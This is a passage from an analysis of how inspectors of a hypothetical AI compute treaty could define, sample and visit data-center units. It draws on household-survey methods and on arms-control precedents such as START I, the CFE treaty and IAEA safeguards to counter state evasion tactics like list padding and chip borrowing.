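If inspectors drew four of the 24 entries with equal chances, A would have a 17% chance of selection. B would have a 31% chance because it is on the list twice. In 46% of samples, all four entries would be small halls.

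Inspectors can find these faults before they travel. The sampling manual of the DHS Program (2012), which supports household health surveys, recommends checking a frame's coverage, distribution, codes, sizes and consistency. Here, the declared total is 90,000 chips higher than the sales records show, which is exactly the size of B. At roughly 1 kilowatt per H100, the grid company's figures for B should be about 90 MW if Birch and Elm declared the same chips, and about 180 MW if they declared different ones.

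The manual also suggests looking for extreme values, which can reveal errors in the listed sizes. Entry A is 14 times as large as the average entry. Its listed size is correct, but the entries differ too much in size for a draw that gives each one an equal chance of selection.

### A model definition

Inspectors do not have to use the entries as declared. In household surveys, first-stage units can be existing administrative areas, such as districts, or areas marked out for the survey, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries*. Survey teams also adjust the size of existing areas. PMA2020's *Segmentation and supplementation Memo* sets a target of about 200 households per area, and teams divide areas that are too large, add to those that are too small, and record each change.

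An AI inspectorate could do the same with limits on computing capacity:

> A first-stage unit consists of one or more whole buildings that contain AI chips on the freeze date. Buildings that the boundary rule joins form one site, whoever owns or rents the chips. If a site has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the inspectorate divides it into as few blocks of neighbouring buildings as possible, with no more than 100,000 in each. A single building above the limit is a block of its own. If a site has fewer than 12,000, the inspectorate combines it with other small sites nearby into a set of at least 12,000. Every building belongs to exactly one unit, and the units stay the same until the next freeze date. Within an hour of inspectors naming a site or set, its operators stop all movement of AI chips into, out of and between its buildings until the inspectors end the standstill. Inspectors may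 enter every hall in the unit, and no operator, hardware owner or tenant may refuse.

The two limits suit this country and would need to change if its total capacity changed. The boundary rule could be the one proposed earlier, which joins buildings within 1 km of each other if they share an operator or a guarded gate.

### From 24 entries to 12 units

The inspectors apply the definition in seven steps.

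1. **List the buildings.** They give each of the 34 buildings a permanent code and record its coordinates, operator, chip owners and capacity. The cloud company supplies the addresses for C in a conversion table.
2. **Merge duplicates.** Both entries for B refer to the same three buildings. The inspectors keep one row per building, with both owners' names, and ask each company to declare only its own chips. Birch declares 55,000 and Elm 35,000.
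3. **Form sites.** The boundary rule turns the 34 buildings into 25 sites: A, B, three in C and 20 in D.
4. **Split the large site.** A is four times the upper limit, so it becomes four blocks of two buildings.
5. **Combine the small sites.** Four of the D halls have only 10,000 H100-equivalents between them, so each set needs five.
6. **Check the totals.** The units must add up to 34 buildings and 600,000 H100-equivalents, with no building missing or listed twice.
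7. **Freeze the list.** Both sides sign it before anyone draws a sample.

| Group | Raw entries | Buildings | Sites | Final units | Capacity per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 blocks | 100,000 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 site | 90,000 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 sites | 20,000 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 sets | 12,500 |
| Total | 24 | 34 | 25 | 12 units | |

Eight of the 12 units are outside A. The chance that four equal-probability draws all miss A is

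(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) = 0.14,

so the chance of reaching A is now 0.86, up from 0.17.

Part of this improvement comes from counting differently, since inspectors now reach A if they draw any one of its four blocks. The chance of entering a particular building in A is a fairer comparison. It rises from 1 in 6 with the raw list, provided the team went through all eight buildings, to 1 in 3 with the new list.

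The D sets need their own rule because their halls are in different towns. At the earlier rates of four team-days per trip and two per building, visiting all five halls in a set would take at least 14 team-days. A block of A would take eight and has eight times the capacity of a D set. Inspectors could instead enter two randomly chosen halls in each set they draw. Each hall would then have a 13% chance of a visit, slightly less than the 17% it had on the raw list.

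### How finely to divide campus A

The upper limit determines the number of blocks. The table shows what would happen if inspectors divided A differently and left the other eight units unchanged.

| A is listed as | Units in total | Chance of reaching A | Chance of entering a given building in A | Team-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 campus | 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 20 |
| 2 blocks of 4 buildings | 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 12 |
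| 4 blocks of 2 buildings | 12 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 8 single buildings | 16 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 6 |

Smaller blocks make inspectors more likely to detect a violation that fills the campus but less likely to detect one confined to a single building. Dividing the campus into four blocks is a reasonable compromise. Each block is also close in size to B, so a visit to either covers similar capacity.

Household surveys usually split large areas after the draw, to save listing work. In Nutrition International's *Module 7. Selecting households and participants*, teams divide large areas after selecting them. In the DHS Program's procedure, the team must then multiply the area's chance of selection by the selected segment's share of the area's households.

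Splitting A after the draw would be a mistake. If A were one of nine units and inspectors picked one of its four blocks after drawing A, each block would have a chance of 4/9 × 1/4, or 1 in 9. Splitting A before the draw gives each block a chance of 1 in 3.

START I, the treaty signed in 1991 to limit US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for listing parts of one location separately. According to an American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, some locations contained more than one inspection site, and the treaty treated these as separate facilities.

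START I also allowed no more than two routine "data update" inspections a year at any one facility. An AI agreement with a similar cap should apply it to each block. A campus-wide cap would prevent some visits whenever inspectors drew three or four of A's blocks, which happens in 7% of equal-probability samples.

### Choosing the four units

Even with the new list, inspectors who gave every unit an equal chance of selection would miss two thirds of the country's capacity about one year in seven. They can avoid this by giving larger units a higher chance, as the DHS Program does with census areas.

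One way is to lay the 12 units end to end on a line 600,000 long, with A's blocks next to each other. Inspectors pick a random point in the first 150,000, then take three more points at intervals of 150,000, and visit the unit at each point. A covers 400,000 of the line, so two or three of the points always fall in A.

This leaves few visits for the small units. The manual describes a compromise for dividing a survey between large and small regions, where each region's share depends on its size raised to a power between 0 and 1. Inspectors could use the square root of each unit's size (a power of one half) to set its length on the line.

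| How inspectors choose four units | Chance of reaching A | A given block of A | B | A given site in C | A given set in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One random block of A, plus three of the other eight units | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| In proportion to the square root of capacity | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| In proportion to capacity | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

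The square-root draw is probably the best of these. It always selects A, and it gives a violator less reason to move to the small halls than the fully proportional draw does. But both draws depend on the host reporting sizes correctly. The equal draw does not use sizes, but a state can defeat it by changing the number of units.

### Twelve nearly empty halls

Before the next freeze date, the state opens 12 new halls with 50 H100-equivalents each, which raises the country's capacity by only 0.1%. If every hall counted as a unit, the list would grow from 12 units to 24, and the chance of reaching A in an equal draw would fall from 0.86 to 0.54.

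This would be easy to notice. The average unit would shrink from 50,000 chips to about 25,000, and the new halls would all have opened shortly before the freeze date. At 1 kilowatt per chip, each new hall would need only about 50 kilowatts for its chips.

Requiring each unit to contain a minimum amount of compute prevents this, but the minimum has to be large. Scher and colleagues use a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents to decide which groups of chips need monitoring. If the same threshold defined a first-stage unit, the state could create 12 extra units of 17 H100s each by moving 204 chips from A, without buying any. Under clause 3 of the model definition, 12 extra units would need at least 144,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of the country's capacity.

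The treaty on conventional forces in Europe also set minimum contents for sites. Under its *Protocol on Inspection*, a military airfield counted only if at least six combat aircraft or helicopters routinely operated from it. A training establishment had to hold at least 30 items of treaty-limited equipment, or more than 12 of one category.

However, if a minimum removed small halls from the list completely, a state could hide chips in them. Nuclear safeguards avoid this by keeping small locations in a separate category. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less is normally not a "facility", but the state still has to report it. (An effective kilogram is a weight adjusted for the type of material.)

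Under the model definition, the 12 new halls join the existing D sets. The list stays at 12 units, and the chance of reaching A stays at 0.86. Each set grows from five halls to about eight, so the inspectors should now choose halls within a set according to capacity. They should still occasionally inspect a nearly empty hall, since it has room for undeclared chips.

As another safeguard, the European treaty eventually required each state to accept inspections of 15% of its objects every year, so a longer list meant more visits. If AI inspectors could visit a third of all units, a list of 24 would give them eight visits and a 0.83 chance of reaching A. But on average four of the eight visits would be to nearly empty halls, so the inspectorate would pay twice as much for slightly worse coverage of A.

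Drawing in proportion to capacity would send fewer visits to the 12 halls. They would have 600 of the country's 600,600 H100-equivalents, so together they would receive an average of 0.004 visits a year.

### Redrawn boundaries

A state can also change the list without opening a single hall. The table shows the effect on an equal draw of four.

| Change to the list | Units | Chance of reaching A |
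|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.86 |
| The 20 D halls become separate units | 28 | 0.48 |
| A becomes one unit | 9 | 0.44 |
| Both changes | 25 | 0.16 |

With both changes, A is slightly less likely to be in the sample than it was on the raw list.

Because building codes are permanent, inspectors can compare the new list with the previous one. If the same 34 buildings appear in different units, the state has changed only the paperwork. Clauses 2 and 3 prevent such changes by having the inspectorate form the blocks and sets. The state can still argue that the boundary rule joins or separates particular buildings, but only before the freeze date.

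Labels need the same care as boundaries. START I limited inspections of bombers on alert, and its negotiators realised that a state could avoid inspection by calling every bomber at a base "alert". The treaty therefore counted a bomber as on alert only if it was loaded with nuclear weapons. For the same reason, the model definition includes any building that contains AI chips, even if the operator calls it a warehouse or closes it for maintenance.

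Boundary changes are most useful to a violator after the draw. Suppose inspectors draw block 2 (buildings 3 and 4) of campus A, and the operator replies that building 3 has just become part of block 3. Under clause 4, the change does not affect the current round, so the inspectors go to both buildings.

Chips need a different rule, because staff have to replace and move them between freeze dates. The IAEA tested a suitable method in 1993 at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in the United States. Staff entered each day's declarations in a computer "mailbox" before they knew whether inspectors would come, and newly declared items were supposed to stay available for an agreed time. According to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, inspectors arrived unannounced eight times in six months. They could then draw conclusions about all the declared items,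 including those that arrived or were made when no inspector was present.

A data center could record chip movements in the same way. If a chip left block 2 on Monday, the mailbox would contain an entry from Monday, and the operator could not invent one on Thursday after inspectors had named the site. The 1993 test is evidence that the procedure is practical, but the plant was cooperative, so the test doesn't show whether the procedure detects cheating.

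### Real changes after the freeze date

Some changes will be genuine, because companies will build, close and sell data centers between draws. Inspectors need a rule for each case.

**A unit grows.** A new building inside a unit's boundary belongs to that unit. The DHS Program has a similar problem when a census area has gained households since the census. Its teams relist the households inside the old boundary, and one option is to interview proportionally more of them. Suppose inspectors planned to open 50 racks in a block they expected to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they find 120,000 on arrival. If the racks are alike, the inspectors should open 60 so that each rack keeps the same chance of selection.

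A site that opens after the list is frozen cannot be sampled until it joins the next list, so inspectors need a separate right to visit it before then. Under START I, each side had 60 days to inspect a new facility after receiving notice of it.

A state could announce that a site has closed and keep running it. START I gave the other party 60 days to check that a closed facility met the standards for elimination. It also allowed up to three inspections a year of formerly declared facilities. An AI site should likewise stay on the list until inspectors confirm that its chips have reached their declared destinations.

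The frozen list also applies when a unit splits or two units merge. Inspectors who draw B visit all three buildings even if Birch has sold one, and two sites in C remain separate units even if one company buys both.

### Chips carried to the next block

The blocks of campus A are close together, so staff can move chips between them after inspectors announce a visit. The IAEA's glossary lists a nuclear equivalent, in which a state borrows material from another facility during an inspection to replace what is missing.

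Suppose the operator has secretly sent 2,500 H100s from block 2 to an undeclared site. When inspectors draw block 2, staff start carrying replacements over from block 3. If they can move 40 eight-chip servers an hour, or 320 chips, replacing all 2,500 takes just under eight hours.

Whether the trick works therefore depends on the notice period. Under the European treaty, inspectors could arrive up to nine hours after naming a site, or later if the terrain was difficult. Nine hours would be enough to replace all 2,500 chips. Under START I, removals had to stop one hour after the time set for naming the site. If all movement at campus A stopped after an hour, staff could replace only 320 chips, and inspectors would find 2,180 missing.

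Borrowing can also leave traces. The replacement chips have serial numbers that the operator declared in block 3, unless staff have changed the labels. Block 3 will use about 2.5 MW less than usual while the chips are gone, and cameras may show servers passing through the loading docks. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors can check on site. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would be more likely to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, than to get access to existing ones.

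Clause 5 stops chip movements in all four blocks at once. This also has a precedent in START I's rules for bases with missiles on road vehicles. Such a base could have several restricted areas, but the team could inspect only one in a routine inspection. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the areas the team had not chosen remained closed until six hours after the pre-inspection procedures. For chips, the standstill should last until inspectors have recorded the serial numbers they need, which could take longer than six hours.

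The computers can keep running during the standstill, and people can come and go if guards check what they carry. Delayed repairs would be the main inconvenience. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year reported for an American supercomputing center, a campus with 400,000 chips would replace about five a day, so a two-day standstill would delay about ten replacements.

Inspectors can make borrowing harder by not revealing which block they have drawn until they reach the campus. If the operator of campus A is 2,500 chips short, it can hide the gap in any one block but not in all four at once, so it needs to know which block the inspectors will count. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors similarly named the site first, received a map of it on arrival, and then had half an hour to choose the military unit to inspect.

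If chips are still missing, inspectors should be able to go where the host says they are. Under the European treaty, the host had to explain any shortfall and say where the missing weapons were, and if more than 15% were missing, the team could go there next. For AI chips, 15% is too lenient, because it would allow 15,000 to be absent from a block of 100,000. A 1% limit would allow only 1,000 and would catch the shortage in this example.

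The treaty also required escorts to give inspectors access to weapons that belonged to the inspected military unit but were in another unit's area on the same site. Inspectors who draw block 2 should likewise be able to see any of its chips that are now in block 3.

Closing all the halls in a D set is harder because they are in different towns. The inspectorate could send one person to each hall to watch the exits while the main team counts chips in two of the halls. It could also use cameras, but would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with them before the next check.

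### A tenant who refuses entry

Suppose inspectors draw campus B, and Elm will not open the hall with its 35,000 H100-equivalents. Elm may refuse indirectly, for example by saying that its lawyer is on the way or that a customer's contract forbids visitors.

As with any refused hall, the inspectors should record the chips as unverified and not accept a substitute. Household surveys have a similar rule. The DHS Program keeps households on its list even if they refused to cooperate when the list was made, and interviewers may not substitute a neighbour. Interviewers who cannot reach someone have to return at least twice, on different days and at different times.

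But surveys also adjust for missing answers, and inspectors should not copy this method. The DHS Program, for example, gives more weight to the households that responded. Suppose inspectors drew four of the 12 units with equal chances, found three clean and could not finish the fourth because of Elm's refusal. With this adjustment, each completed visit would represent four units instead of three. The estimate would be zero violations among all 12 units, which would treat Elm's refusal as uninformative. Inspectors should instead report three clean units and one unverified unit.

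Clause 6 attaches the right of access to the site, so Elm cannot avoid it by saying that it never signed the agreement. National law could give effect to the clause by forbidding a facility operator to house AI chips in any hall that it cannot open to inspectors. If Elm then refused access, the operator would be in breach too, so the operator would have a reason to settle access when it writes the lease.

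Elm may still have secrets to protect. The IAEA's rules on managed access let a state protect commercially sensitive information, provided this does not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material or activities are present. Under the European treaty, escorts who closed off a sensitive point had to declare whether it contained any weapons covered by the inspection, and how many, and satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. Elm could protect its secrets on the same terms, as long as inspectors could count its chips.

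If Elm continues to refuse, the inspectors should keep watching the exits for as long as the agreement allows and return within days. B should also be included automatically in the next year's sample, in addition to the usual four draws. If the other 11 units have equal chances of selection, those four draws would reach A with a probability of 0.89, so the extra visit to B would not reduce A's chance of inspection.

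A violator might still choose to have a refusal recorded rather than let inspectors find its undeclared chips. The agreement therefore has to specify a penalty for refusal at least as severe as the penalty for a false declaration. For example, it could suspend the company's right to buy or operate AI chips.
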